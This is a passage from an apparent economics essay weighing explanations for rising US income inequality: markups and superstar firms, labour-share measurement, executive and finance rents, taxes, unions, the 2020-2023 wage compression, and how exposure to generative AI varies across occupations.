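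The output elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when a firm uses 1 per cent more variable inputs. Suppose a firm has an output elasticity of 0.85, sales of $150 million and variable costs of $100 million. Spending 1 per cent more on variable inputs, or $1 million, raises output by 0.85 per cent, which is worth $1.275 million at current prices. Each extra dollar of cost therefore produces goods that sell for $1.275, so the price is 27.5 per cent above cost, a markup of 1.275.

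De Loecker and his colleagues applied the formula to publicly traded companies, which employ about 29 per cent of private-sector workers. The average markup, weighted by sales, rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. The median did not change, while the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 50 to 150 per cent. About two-thirds of the increase in the average came from sales moving to firms with high markups.

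One objection concerns which costs count as variable. The estimate uses the cost of goods sold, an accounting item that includes materials and production workers' pay but excludes overhead such as advertising, sales staff and executives' salaries. If the firm in the example spends $10 million less on production and $10 million more on marketing, its measured markup rises from 1.28 to 1.42, although its prices and profits stay the same. Overhead grew from 15 to 21 per cent of listed companies' costs, so this kind of shift in spending could explain some of the measured rise in markups. James Traina, who raised the objection in 2018, found a smaller increase.

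De Loecker and his colleagues reply that profits rose from about 1 per cent of sales to 8 per cent, even after they subtracted overhead and the cost of capital. This is a better test, but its result depends on the assumed cost of capital, which includes a constant 12 per cent a year for depreciation and risk combined. If investors came to demand a higher return for bearing risk, the calculation would count the extra as profit.

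A more damaging objection is that the sample was incomplete. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications: Comment*, found that the original computer code had dropped 27 per cent of the observations, which the article did not mention. Most came from companies that had not reported overhead separately, which at times included Ford, Delta and UPS. The markup formula does not use overhead, so there was no obvious reason to leave them out. With these companies restored and finance excluded, the average markup rose from just under 30 per cent in the mid-1980s to only about 35 per cent in 2016.

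Excluding finance is reasonable because the database records the interest banks receive as sales but usually doesn't include the interest they pay in the cost of goods sold. By this measure, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 2,130 per cent in 2016. The original sample had already left out most of the sector.

himaginary (2025), in *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味* ("The rise of market power and its macroeconomic implications"), reprints the abstract of a reply by De Loecker and his colleagues. They blame the new result on small drug companies with costs but hardly any sales, which distort the estimated elasticities. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry, and their result barely changed. De Loecker and Eeckhout maintain in a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, that markups and profit rates have risen since 1980, in the United States and around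 the world.

The critics' argument is stronger, so the rise in markups from 21 to 61 per cent is not a safe basis for explaining the divergence. But the critics' figures also show sales moving towards firms with high markups, while existing firms' markups fell on average. The superstar explanation requires this shift in sales, which appears in both versions of the data.

### Better firms or weaker competition?

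A few firms can take a growing share of sales because they make better or cheaper products, or because they buy their rivals and keep newcomers out. The labour share can fall in either case. The reason for their growth matters for policy, since breaking up a firm that grew by being efficient could raise prices, while breaking up one that restrains competition could lower them.

The median markup did not rise, and outside manufacturing the average firm's payroll grew relative to its sales. If competition were weakening across the economy, most firms should have been able to raise their markups, and the typical firm's labour share should have fallen. Autor and colleagues also found that productivity and innovation grew faster in the industries that were becoming more concentrated. Europe had similar trends, although its competition authorities had acted more aggressively against large firms.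 This evidence suggests that more productive firms were winning customers, though Autor and his colleagues allow that weak antitrust enforcement may matter in some industries, such as health care.

National figures can also give the wrong impression of how much choice customers have. If ten equally large towns each have one independent grocer, and a chain opens a shop in every town and takes half the trade, the largest grocer's national share rises from 10 to 50 per cent, but each town now has two grocers instead of one. Research by Benkard, Yurukoglu and Anthony Lee Zhang, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021), similarly found that concentration in the markets for particular products had fallen since 1994, both nationally and locally, and had risen only across broader sectors. Even so, 42 per cent of the industries they studied were "highly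 concentrated" under the government's merger guidelines.

Studies of single industries reach similar conclusions. Nathan Miller's *Rising Market Power* surveys industries with good data over several decades and identifies technology as the main cause of change, though it strengthened market power in only some of them. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2026), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, conclude that the evidence does not show a widespread decline in competition. The website The Sling accuses them of dismissing a growing body of research and people's experience of consolidation. Miller and Yurukoglu also wrote the comment on markups with Benkard, so these conclusions are not all independent.

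De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2021), in *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*, find that their model matches the data only if both technology and market structure change. In the model, people gain when sales move to more productive firms but lose more from high prices and overhead, so welfare was 9 per cent lower in 2016 than in 1980. The size of that loss is doubtful because the model was fitted to the disputed rise in markups. The evidence as a whole favours the view that more productive firms won market share, but it does not rule out that some of them later used their position to hold back rivals.

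### Information technology as a cause of concentration

Computers may be one reason the best firms pulled ahead. Suppose a stock-control system costs $50 million to build and cuts a retailer's costs by 1 per cent. A chain with annual costs of $20 billion saves $200 million a year, so it builds the system. A chain with annual costs of $1 billion would save only $10 million a year, so it may decide not to build one, and its larger rival can then undercut it. Autor and colleagues give Walmart's investment in logistics as an example of spending that smaller competitors probably could not have matched. They found that the link between rising concentration and a falling labour share was almost twice as strong in high-tech industries as in others.

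This suggests, but does not show, that computers caused the concentration. Information technology can also help small firms. If a software company later sells the stock-control system for $1 million, the smaller chain can buy it too.

To the extent that computers made large firms dominant, the estimated contributions of technology and market power to the divergence overlap.

Automation and market power should still leave different traces in the data. Automation raises the share of income that pays for machines, while market power raises pure profit, which is what remains after a firm has paid for labour and capital. According to Autor and his colleagues, Simcha Barkai found in 2017 that the profit share had risen while the share paying for capital had fallen, which fits market power better than automation. But *Fact of the Week* (2023), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes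 a study by Thomas Hasenzagl and Luis Pérez of the University of Minnesota in which market power rose after the 1970s and the profit share did not. Both findings depend on how researchers estimate the cost of capital and overhead.

The two mechanisms probably operated at the same time. When Autor and his colleagues controlled for how much capital each manufacturing industry used, the link between concentration and the labour share hardly changed. Acemoglu and Restrepo's result also held when they controlled for market power.

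### Pay differences between firms

Superstar firms could also widen the pay gap between workers if they share their profits with their own staff and other employers cannot match the pay. *Firming Up Inequality* (Song, Price and colleagues, 2019) used linked records of American workers and their employers to break down the rise in earnings inequality from 1978 to 2013, measured by the variance of log earnings. Two-thirds of the rise came from growing differences in average pay between firms, and one-third from growing differences in pay within firms.

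Song and his colleagues found that firms' average pay diverged because their mix of workers changed. Highly paid people became more likely to work for firms that pay everyone well, and more likely to work with one another. On the whole, the gap between what different firms would pay the same person did not grow, so the two-thirds figure supports the superstar explanation less than it seems to.

When highly paid people cluster in the same firms without any change in pay, inequality between firms rises but total inequality does not. Suppose two firms each employ five engineers at $100,000 and five cleaners at $30,000, so average pay is $65,000 at both. If one firm takes all the engineers and the other all the cleaners, average pay becomes $100,000 at one and $30,000 at the other, but everyone earns the same as before. Total inequality rises if the engineers instead move to a firm that pays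 all its staff a premium. Wilmers and Aeppli (2021), in *Consolidated Advantage*, find that the people who benefit from high-paying workplaces are increasingly those in high-paying occupations. They mention market power as one of several possible sources of a workplace's premium, along with unions.

There is little evidence that superstar firms widened pay gaps mainly by paying their own workers more. If concentration contributed to the divergence, it more likely did so through profits.

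### How much of the fall comes from measurement?

The measured shift of income from wages to profits depends partly on accounting. Autor and his colleagues describe a general consensus that the fall in the labour share is real, but economists disagree about its size.

Business owners can often choose whether to take their income as salary or profit. A dental practice might have a value added of $500,000, of which $200,000 goes to staff and $300,000 to the dentist who owns it. If she takes $200,000 as salary and the rest as profit, the practice's labour share is 80 per cent. If she takes everything as profit, it is 40 per cent, although she does the same work for the same money. In a 2019 study cited by Autor and his colleagues, Matthew Smith and others found that such choices could explain only a minority of the decline in the labour share.

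Self-employment also makes the labour share hard to measure. If a self-employed plumber earns $80,000, that income pays for both his work and the use of his van, and statisticians have to estimate how to divide it between labour and capital. Their estimates distort the trend if they become more or less accurate over time. This distortion cannot explain the fall in the census data, which leave out self-employed people who have no staff.

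Intangible investment, such as spending on software, could matter much more. Take a company with sales of $100 million that buys nothing from other firms and pays $60 million in wages. Within that wage bill, pay for programmers who write the company's own software rises from $2 million to $10 million. If statisticians treat the software as a running cost, the labour share stays at 60 per cent. If they treat it as an investment, they add its value to the company's output, so value added rises from $102 million to $110 million and the labour share falls from 59 to 55 per cent. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng argued in 2018 that the American labour share would have fallen little if statisticians had treated all intangible investment as a running cost.

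It is reasonable to count software as an investment, since it can earn money for its owner for years. But it goes out of date quickly, and the income a company needs to replace it doesn't make the company's owners richer. The usual measure of the labour share doesn't subtract these replacement costs, so it overstates how much owners have gained.

Autor and his colleagues note that the accounting treatment of software cannot change the ratio of payroll to sales. This answers the measurement objection well for manufacturing, where the ratio fell by 6.7 percentage points between 1982 and 2012, but less well for sectors where it barely fell. Measurement could therefore account for a modest part of the economy-wide fall in the labour share or for most of it, depending on how intangibles are treated.

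### Who owns the capital?

Even a real fall in the labour share widens the gap between people only if capital income is more unequal than wages. If every household earned the same wage and owned an equal part of every company, each would gain in profits what it lost in pay. More generally, if the distribution of wages and of capital income stays the same:

change in a group's income share = fall in the labour share × (group's share of capital income − group's share of wages)

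The top 1 per cent of earners received 13.8 per cent of wages in 2020, and the wealthiest 1 per cent of households held 30.8 per cent of wealth in 2024. If these were the same people and capital income were distributed in the same way as wealth, each one-point fall in the labour share would add 0.17 points to their share of all income. A fall of 9 points, as in the worked example, would add about 1.5 points. If they owned half of the shares in the companies that gained, the same fall would add 3.3 points. Ownership of companies is more concentrated than ownership of housing, so the smaller estimate is probably too low.

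The fall in the labour share is large enough to matter and may have widened the divergence after 2000, but it came too late to have started it. Manufacturing's labour share was already falling in the 1980s, but the economy-wide share was fairly stable until about 2000. By then the top 1 per cent's share of wages had reached its 2020 level, and half of the rise in the 90/50 wage ratio, which contains no capital income, had already happened.

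## Rent-seeking, bargaining power and policy

The top 1 per cent's share of wages nearly doubled before 2000, which a shift of income from wages to profits cannot explain. Many economists attribute the rise to bargaining power. In their view, executives and bankers became better at getting high pay while ordinary workers lost unions and legal protections. They also think different policies would have produced a smaller gap, even with the same computers.

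### Rents and rewards for talent

Automation removes rents from ordinary workers' pay, but people at the top can earn rents too. A rent is any income above what is needed to bring the work or capital into use. Suppose two chief executives each earn $5 million. A rival company expects the first to add $5 million to its profits, and would hire her if her employer paid any less. The second has no other offer above $2 million, but his friends on the board approve his pay. Her pay is the market's reward for a scarce talent, but $3 million of his is a rent, for which shareholders get nothing extra in return. Rent-seeking is the effort to get such income, for example by courting directors or lobbying for a law that keeps competitors out.

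Income alone doesn't show how people earned it, so it helps to know what the best-paid people do. *Jobs and Income Growth of Top Earners* (Bakija, Cole and Heim, 2012) used the occupations that Americans report on their tax returns. Executives, managers, supervisors and finance professionals made up about 60 per cent of the top 0.1 per cent of earners and accounted for 70 per cent of the increase in that group's share of national income from 1979 to 2005. Most of the increase came from salaries and business income rather than investments.

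Incomes also diverged within occupations, even within the top 1 per cent. This could be because the very best in an occupation can reach far more customers than before, or because some managers have more power than others to set their own pay. A technology that makes managers in general more productive would not explain this divergence.

### Executives and bankers

Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier argued in 2008 that the growth of companies could explain higher executive pay without any rents. A chief executive who raises a company's value by 0.1 per cent adds $1 million at a company worth $1 billion and $100 million at one worth $100 billion, so large companies should bid more for a small difference in ability. But Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found that executive pay grew very little between the Second World War and the mid-1970s, although companies grew a great deal.

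Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan looked for rents by separating performance from luck. If a company's shares rise only because the whole market rises, its chief executive has done nothing to earn a bonus. Bakija and colleagues report that Bertrand and Mullainathan found luck influenced pay as much as effort did, but had less influence in better-governed companies. Pay in shares or options rises with the market even if the board is honest, so rewards for luck alone are weak evidence of rents, but the difference between well and badly governed companies is harder to explain without rents.

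Using a century of evidence on finance, Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, found that finance workers earned about the same as other workers with similar education until 1990. By 2006 they earned 50 per cent more on average, and the premium for top executives was 250 per cent. Philippon and Reshef estimate that greater earnings risk explains about half of the increase in the average premium, and that changes in firm size explain about a fifth of the executives' premium. In an earlier version, *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry* (2009), they attributed 30 to 50 per cent of the pay gap between finance and other industries since the mid-1990s to rents.

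Computers are a poor explanation for this pattern, because bankers' pay was also unusually high around 1930. It fell under the tight financial regulation that followed and rose again after deregulation. The estimate of rents is less certain than the timing, because it is what remains after accounting for measurable differences and could include abilities that education and job titles do not capture.

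### Did lower taxes make bargaining pay?

In 1980 the top federal income tax rate was 70 per cent, so an executive who talked the board into another $1 million kept $300,000 of it. At the 35 per cent rate of 2006, the same executive would have kept $650,000. In *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (2014), Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva argued that lower top rates had given executives more reason to bargain hard for pay.

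The rent-seeking argument depends on why reported top incomes rise after a tax cut. Top earners may work harder, which adds to output. They may also report income that they previously hid or took in another form, or win a larger share of what their company already earns. Only the extra work should make the economy grow faster.

"Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes", a 2014 paper by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva, compared 18 rich countries since 1960 and found that the top 1 per cent's share of pre-tax income rose most where governments had cut top tax rates most. From the 1970s to the late 2000s, the United States cut its top rate by about 35 percentage points, and the top 1 per cent's share rose by about 10 percentage points. Both changed much less in France and Germany. Countries with large tax cuts did not grow noticeably faster, as one would expect if top earners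 had bargained for more rather than produced more. The paper also found that when top tax rates were low, American chief executives were paid more for company gains outside their control.

The correlation is striking, but it comes from few countries, and governments that cut top taxes often deregulated finance and weakened unions in the same years. Growth also depends on so many other things that the effect of extra work by top earners might not be visible. American top incomes kept rising after 1993, when the top rate went up from 31 to 39.6 per cent, which a simple tax explanation would not predict. And if Auten and Splinter are right that the American top share rose much less than tax returns suggest, the United States, the most important case in the comparison, provides weaker evidence.

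### The same computers in different countries

The comparison is more useful for testing whether technology explains the rise in top incomes. French, German and American companies could all buy the same processors and office software, so if computers alone had raised top incomes, top shares should have risen by similar amounts in all three countries. They did not. Similarly, the return to skill did not rise in Germany in the 1980s, when computers spread through its offices.

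In *Wages and Human Capital in Finance*, Boustanifar, Grant and Reshef (2016) found that the relative pay of skilled finance workers rose in most but not all of the developed economies they studied from 1970 to 2005, and by differing amounts. Skilled pay in finance accounted for 36 per cent of the increases in the overall skill premium.

Defenders of the technological explanation can answer that a technology's effect depends on where people use it. In a model by Jones, the web raises successful entrepreneurs' incomes, lower top tax rates raise them further, and new competitors hold them down. Countries with different taxes and barriers to competition would get different top income shares from the same technology. The United States also produces much of the world's software, so the profits from software used in a French office may go to an owner in California.

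This answer is reasonable, but it implies that technology alone was not enough. If American top incomes rose because computers arrived in a country with low taxes and a deregulated financial sector, then technology and policy together caused the rise.

### The case for markets and owners' work

Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh doubt that friendly boards explain much of the rise in top incomes. In work published in 2010, they estimated that top executives of listed companies outside finance made up no more than 6.5 per cent of any of the highest income brackets they examined. In a 2013 essay, *It's the Market*, they added that pay had also risen at the top of professions where company boards don't set it, including among hedge fund managers, lawyers and athletes. They argued that technology and globalisation better explain the rise, because they let talented people work on a larger scale. For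 example, a fund manager can run $10 billion with much the same effort as $1 billion, and a singer can reach listeners everywhere.

The range of professions is good evidence against a theory that relies only on captive boards. It is weaker evidence against the tax explanation, since an athlete or a law partner also keeps more of a raise when tax rates fall. It also doesn't explain why top shares rose so much less in continental Europe, where talented people had access to the same technology.

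Another objection is that income inequality since 2000 has grown mainly through the profits of partnerships and similar private firms, most strongly in the top 0.01 per cent. Equitable Growth's *U.S. income inequality trends in the 21st century* summarises this finding by Fatih Guvenen and Greg Kaplan, and counts the profits as income from capital. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick tested that classification in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), using tax records that link 11 million firms to their owners. Profits fell by about three-quarters after an owner retired or died prematurely, whereas profits from buildings, machines or a brand should have continued. The typical top earner therefore gets most of their income from work, much of it in mid-sized firms such as medical practices and consultancies.

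The result makes idle wealth a poor explanation for most top incomes, but income from work can include rent. Suppose a state lets only one person in a county sell a certain brand of car, and she earns $1 million a year, of which $700,000 comes from the lack of competition. If she dies and her customers go to a dealer in the next county, her firm's profits collapse, even though most of her income was rent. The test separates income from work from income from capital, but it does not show how much of the income from work depended on protection from competitors.

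### Unions, the minimum wage and employers' power

Workers lower down the pay scale may have lost rents that they used to receive. Union membership fell from 20.1 per cent of employees in 1983 to 9.9 per cent in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Unions raise their members' pay and make it more equal. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld estimated in 2011 that the decline of unions explained about a third of the growth in wage inequality among men in the private sector from 1973 to 2007, and about a fifth among women. These estimates include an effect on non-union employers, who may pay more equally in places where unions are strong. Automation and imports also closed unionised factories, so their effects partly overlap with the effect of weaker unions.

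DiNardo and Card blamed most of the early jump in inequality on the minimum wage, which stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while inflation cut its value by nearly a third. But a 2016 study by David Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith found that the minimum wage affected inequality less than half as much as earlier research had found.

The minimum wage has also mattered more recently. *The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023) found that between 2015 and 2019 the lowest wages rose relative to the median only in states with a minimum wage above the federal level. A 10 per cent increase in a state's minimum wage was associated with a rise of about 4 per cent in the 10th-percentile wage, but had no effect on the gap between the median and the 90th percentile.

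Employers can also hold down pay if their workers find it hard to leave. In the model that Autor and colleagues use:

pay = [ε ÷ (1 + ε)] × value the worker adds

Here ε is the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows if it pays 1 per cent more. If ε is 4, a worker who adds $20 an hour earns $16. If workers become more willing to change jobs and ε rises to 9, the same worker earns $18. With perfect competition, ε would be infinite and the worker would earn the full $20.

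Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers put more weight on workers' loss of power than on employers' gains. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020), they argue that weaker unions, pressure from shareholders and less generous employers let companies keep income they used to share with staff. They estimate that workers' rents fell from about 12 per cent of non-financial companies' net output in the early 1980s to about 6 per cent in the 2010s. Their explanation also fits the 2010s, when unemployment fell very low without much inflation, because workers with little power do not push up wages. Growing monopolies would explain higher profits but not the low inflation.

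The estimate of 12 and 6 per cent assumes that much of the extra pay in certain industries and large firms is rent. Autor and colleagues cite research by David Card and others in which only about a fifth of the variation in pay between industries reflected differences in what employers paid similar workers, and most of the rest reflected workers' skills. Automation would also reduce workers' rents if firms automate high-rent jobs first. There is good evidence that worker power has declined, but the decline alone does not rule out technology as a cause.

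### The wage compression of 2020 to 2023

After the pandemic, bargaining conditions changed much faster than technology usually does. Autor, Dube and McGrew studied hourly wages in the government's monthly household survey from January 2015 to June 2023. The survey covers 60,000 households and asks a quarter of them about earnings each month. The table shows the change in the 90/10 wage ratio, in log points, over this period and two earlier ones.

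| Period | Change in the 90/10 ratio |
|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | −23.7 |
| 1979–2019 | +28.6 |
| 2019–2023 | −8.6 |

The recent fall in wage inequality reversed 30 per cent of the rise since 1979. An earlier version of the research by Autor and colleagues gave about a quarter, and the November 2023 version of *The Unexpected Compression* gave nearly 40 per cent. The Economic Policy Institute's wage series implies only about a fifth. All of these are large changes for such a short time. Almost three-quarters of the fall came from low wages catching up with the median, and real pay at the 10th percentile rose by 7.8 per cent between January 2020 and June 2023.

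Job losses among low-paid people do not explain the narrowing, which was slightly larger when Autor and colleagues held the make-up of the workforce constant. Minimum wages explain little of it, since the ratio fell as much in states that kept the federal minimum as in states with a higher one.

Their explanation is that employers had to compete for workers. When vacancies are plentiful, a cook earning $11 an hour is more likely to hear of a job at $14. Low-paying employers then lose staff and have to raise wages, while people who already have the best jobs gain little from new offers. Inequality among similar workers should therefore fall, and those who change jobs should gain the most.

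Much of the evidence fits. Among workers under 40 with no more than a high-school education, the share who changed employers each month rose from 3.2 per cent before the pandemic to a peak of 4.0 per cent in 2021. This group's annual wage growth improved by 1.3 log points relative to everyone else's, entirely because of larger gains from changing jobs. Young workers who stayed with their employer did no better than other stayers, and their pay did not keep up with inflation. About 65 per cent of the fall in wage inequality after 2019 occurred among people of similar age and education.

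States with tighter labour markets, meaning lower unemployment and more job changes, had faster wage growth. If one state's market was one standard deviation tighter than another's, wages grew about 5 percentage points faster a year for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and about 2 points faster for other workers. The direct test of the theory is less conclusive. Young, less educated workers became more likely to leave low-paying jobs, but the survey is small, and in most versions of the test chance could explain the increase.

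Aboobaker and Skott (2025), in *The recent compression of US wage inequality*, accept that tight labour markets help low-paid workers but think they explain too little of the recent fall in inequality. The 90/10 wage ratio was already falling in the first half of 2021, when every common measure of tightness was still below its 2019 level. They emphasise relief payments, which let people turn down bad jobs, and the sudden reopening of restaurants and hotels. Employment in leisure and hospitality had fallen by 48 per cent in two months, and employers then rushed to rehire.

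The timing supports them on the early part of the wage compression. Autor and colleagues themselves list relief payments and broken ties with old employers as possible reasons workers changed jobs more readily. Both accounts attribute higher pay at the bottom to workers' stronger bargaining position, but they differ on whether a government could repeat the effect by keeping unemployment low, without another shutdown.

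### What has happened since

Dube, in *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, found that low-paid workers had kept most of their relative wage gains through November 2025, with or without adjustments for age, education and sex. But they stopped catching up that year as the job market weakened. Gould and Fast report that unemployment rose from 3.4 per cent in April 2023 to 4.4 per cent in December 2025, and that companies were hiring at rates last seen in 2013.

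The typical raise for people who changed jobs also fell, from 20 per cent in 2022 to 7 per cent in July 2025, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2025). It recovered to 12.5 per cent by July 2026, mostly among lower-paid hourly workers, according to CBS News' *How lower-paid workers are getting their biggest pay raise in years*. The Atlanta Fed's *Wage Growth Tracker* (2026) shows a smaller advantage in August, when wages grew 5.0 per cent for people who had changed jobs and 3.6 per cent for those who had not. By early December, prices had been rising faster than wages for about six months, an economist told Marketplace (*Wages aren't keeping up with prices. Consumers feel that pressure*, 2026).

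Low unemployment does not guarantee rising real pay. Garcia and Glasner (2026) make this point about the past year in *The Chart that Explains Work in America*, but they also find that broad wage growth since the mid-1990s occurred almost entirely when unemployment stayed low for at least three years. Wage inequality, they find, rose sharply only during two long periods of weak wage growth, from 1982 to 1996 and from the early 2000s to the mid-2010s. Aboobaker and Skott see no clear link between employment and the 90/10 ratio before 2019, but their data leave out people earning more than $150,000 a year. The long-run effect of tight labour markets is less certain than their effect in 2021.

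### The reply from technology

The 90/10 wage ratio fell even though offices moved online after 2020 and generative AI came into wide use before the period ended. Technological progress therefore does not have to widen the wage gap if workers have enough bargaining power.

Technology could still have been slowly raising the 90/10 ratio during the compression while a brief, stronger shock lowered it. The ratio rose by about 0.7 log points a year between 1979 and 2019. If technology had caused all of that rise and continued at the same pace, it would have added 2.5 points over the three and a half years of the compression. Tight labour markets and relief payments would then have had to take off 11.1 points to produce the observed fall of 8.6.

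The task model also allows for wage gains at the bottom, since employers could not easily replace cooks, cleaners and carers with computers when those workers became scarce. Technology also let many well-paid people work from home, a benefit that wage data do not include. Workers value this option at about 8 per cent of their pay, so the gap in total compensation probably narrowed somewhat less than the gap in wages.

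The compression also did little to reverse the upper part of the divergence, including the rise in the 90/50 wage ratio. According to the estimates that Aboobaker and Skott use, the top 1 per cent's share of income rose from 18.2 per cent in 2020 to 20.7 per cent in 2023, while low-paid workers were making their fastest gains in decades.

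## Which workers' tasks AI does, and how this differs from earlier computers

Generative AI reached offices towards the end of the wage compression, and it can do more than the routine tasks that earlier computers took over. Barr (2026) points out in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that an AI model learns from examples, so it can do complex work that nobody has managed to reduce to rules. Well-paid professionals do much of this work. AI could raise their pay, which would widen the wage gap, or replace them, which would narrow it.

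### How researchers measure exposure

Most research on the question starts from AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or help with. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by a team led by OpenAI. As *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) explains, human and AI judges assessed whether a language model of early 2023 could at least halve the time needed for tasks in a government catalogue of occupations, without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

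Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, repeated the exercise for a modern AI agent, with seven newer models as judges. They weight each task by the time it takes:

exposure of an occupation = sum of (share of working time × task score)

Suppose a customer service representative spends 40 per cent of the day answering written questions, 40 per cent changing orders in the company's own system, and 20 per cent handling returned goods. A chatbot can answer the questions and, if connected to the company's system, change the orders, but it cannot handle the goods. The exposure score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.6.

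Giving tasks that need extra software a weight of 0.5 is a convention. The representative would score 0.4 if those tasks counted for nothing and 0.8 if they counted in full. The choice of weight greatly changes the national figures. The table shows how many Americans, in millions, work in occupations that score above 0.5. It uses Mouchel and colleagues' original ratings, which they later adjusted to match actual use.

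| Credit for tasks that need extra software | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 |

Headlines about how many jobs AI "exposes" therefore mean little unless they state this choice. The figure also depends on how exposure is rated. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) simulated workers doing tasks with a model's help and found that 47 per cent of occupations had at least half their tasks at a medium or high level of exposure. The share was 69 per cent when tasks were rated with a written rubric instead.

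Another approach is to look at what people already use AI for. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts a task as covered if its records show enough work-related use for that task and AI could speed it up according to the 2023 ratings. It gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use that helps a person do the task. The representative in the example would score 0.4 if Claude's users had automated answering questions but nothing else, and 0.2 if they only used Claude to help write the answers.

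Usage records rarely show the user's occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, note that more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. Most of these users were probably working on a report or a contract as part of another job. Bick and colleagues instead surveyed workers, showing them the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asking which ones they used AI for.

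Measures of AI use disagree about customer service representatives. Anthropic ranks them second among all occupations, behind programmers. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, only 30 per cent of representatives used AI at work, although the occupation's 2023 exposure score predicted 61 per cent. Rules about confidential data and standard procedures may limit their use. The measures also differ because much of the customer service work Anthropic observes comes through software that companies connect directly to Claude. When a company's chatbot answers a customer, no representative has used AI, so a survey of representatives can miss the AI use that replaces them.

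### Robots, software and AI

Before generative AI existed, Michael Webb of Stanford compared how exposed jobs were to different technologies. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) measured how much the wording of each technology's patents overlapped with descriptions of what people do in their jobs. If many robot patents describe lifting and welding, for example, jobs that involve lifting and welding count as exposed to robots. The table shows his results beside two measures from 2026.

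| Technology | Measure | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Patents (Webb) | Low-paid workers |
| Conventional software | Patents (Webb) | Middle-paid workers |
| AI before 2019 | Patents (Webb) | High-paid workers in nonroutine jobs |
| Generative AI | Task ratings (Mouchel and colleagues) | Highest-paid fifth, with a score of 0.49 against 0.13 for the lowest-paid fifth |
| Generative AI | Claude usage (Anthropic) | Most exposed quarter of workers, who earn 47 per cent more than those with no exposure |

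The pattern by education is similar. In Anthropic's data, people with postgraduate degrees make up 17.4 per cent of the most exposed group and 4.5 per cent of the unexposed group. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of earlier automation, by contrast, workers with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks, and those in the middle and lower middle of the wage scale lost the most.

How steeply exposure rises with pay is less certain. Equitable Growth uses a measure based on actual use and finds only a slight positive link between exposure and earnings. But the lowest-paid workers are not the most exposed on any of these measures, so AI at least exposes a different group of workers than earlier robots and office software did.

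### Replacement or assistance?

Workers with the same high exposure score may gain or lose from AI, depending on how much sales grow. Suppose a translation agency sells 1,000 pages a week, each page takes an hour, and AI halves the time. If lower prices raise sales to 1,500 pages, the agency needs 750 hours of work instead of 1,000, and some translators lose their jobs. If sales triple, it needs 1,500 hours and has to hire.

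*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) uses patents from earlier technologies to compare those that save labour with those that make workers more useful. Labour-saving technologies lowered the earnings of exposed blue-collar and white-collar workers. The other kind raised the total wages paid to exposed groups, mainly because employers hired more people.

AI's effect on workers also depends on which tasks within a job it does, and Anthropic cites several recent papers on this. Menaka Hampole and colleagues argue that exposure to AI lowers demand for workers on average, but less so if it is concentrated in a few tasks, because people can spend the time they save on the others. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb describe jobs in which employment might not change until AI does every task. David Autor and Neil Thompson focus on how much expertise the remaining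 tasks require. If AI takes over an accountant's data entry, fewer people can do the harder work that remains, which should support accountants' pay. If it takes over the judgement and leaves the data entry, many more people can do the job, and pay should fall.

Exposure scores add all of these cases together, and they do not predict AI use very well. Of the six scores that Bick and colleagues tested, the best explained 53 per cent of the differences in AI use between occupations and the worst explained less than 1 per cent.

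### Narrower gaps within jobs, wider gaps between them

Two lines of research seem to give opposite answers about inequality.

In experiments within a single job, AI usually helps the weakest workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied technical support agents at a large software company, some of whom had an assistant based on an OpenAI model. The assistant raised productivity by 14 per cent on average, and by much more among new and less skilled agents, according to *AI's impact on income inequality in the US* (Manning, 2024). Barr describes an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first unaided and then with AI. AI cut the time they took by 40 per cent and raised the quality by 18 per cent, and those who had done worst unaided improved most.

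Both studies are of early models, which mainly supplied text for a person to use or change, so the results may not hold for agents that carry out a whole assignment. A novice gains a great deal from seeing a good answer. But if an agent writes and sends the answer, the remaining work is to set the task, check the result and deal with exceptions, and experienced people may be better at that. Sam Manning, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI who co-wrote *GPTs are GPTs*, expects the least skilled customer support workers to be among the first to lose their jobs if AI becomes able to carry out whole assignments.

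Across occupations, Manning thinks the gains from AI are likely to go mainly to people who are already well paid. In the 2023 ratings, the scope for AI to raise productivity peaks in jobs paying about $90,000 a year and stays high above that. People who work at a computer can easily use AI in their work, while roofers and cleaners have much less use for it. Most of the experiments that found larger gains for weaker workers were also in fairly well-paid professions such as law, software and consulting. The exception is customer service, which is at around the 20th percentile of income.

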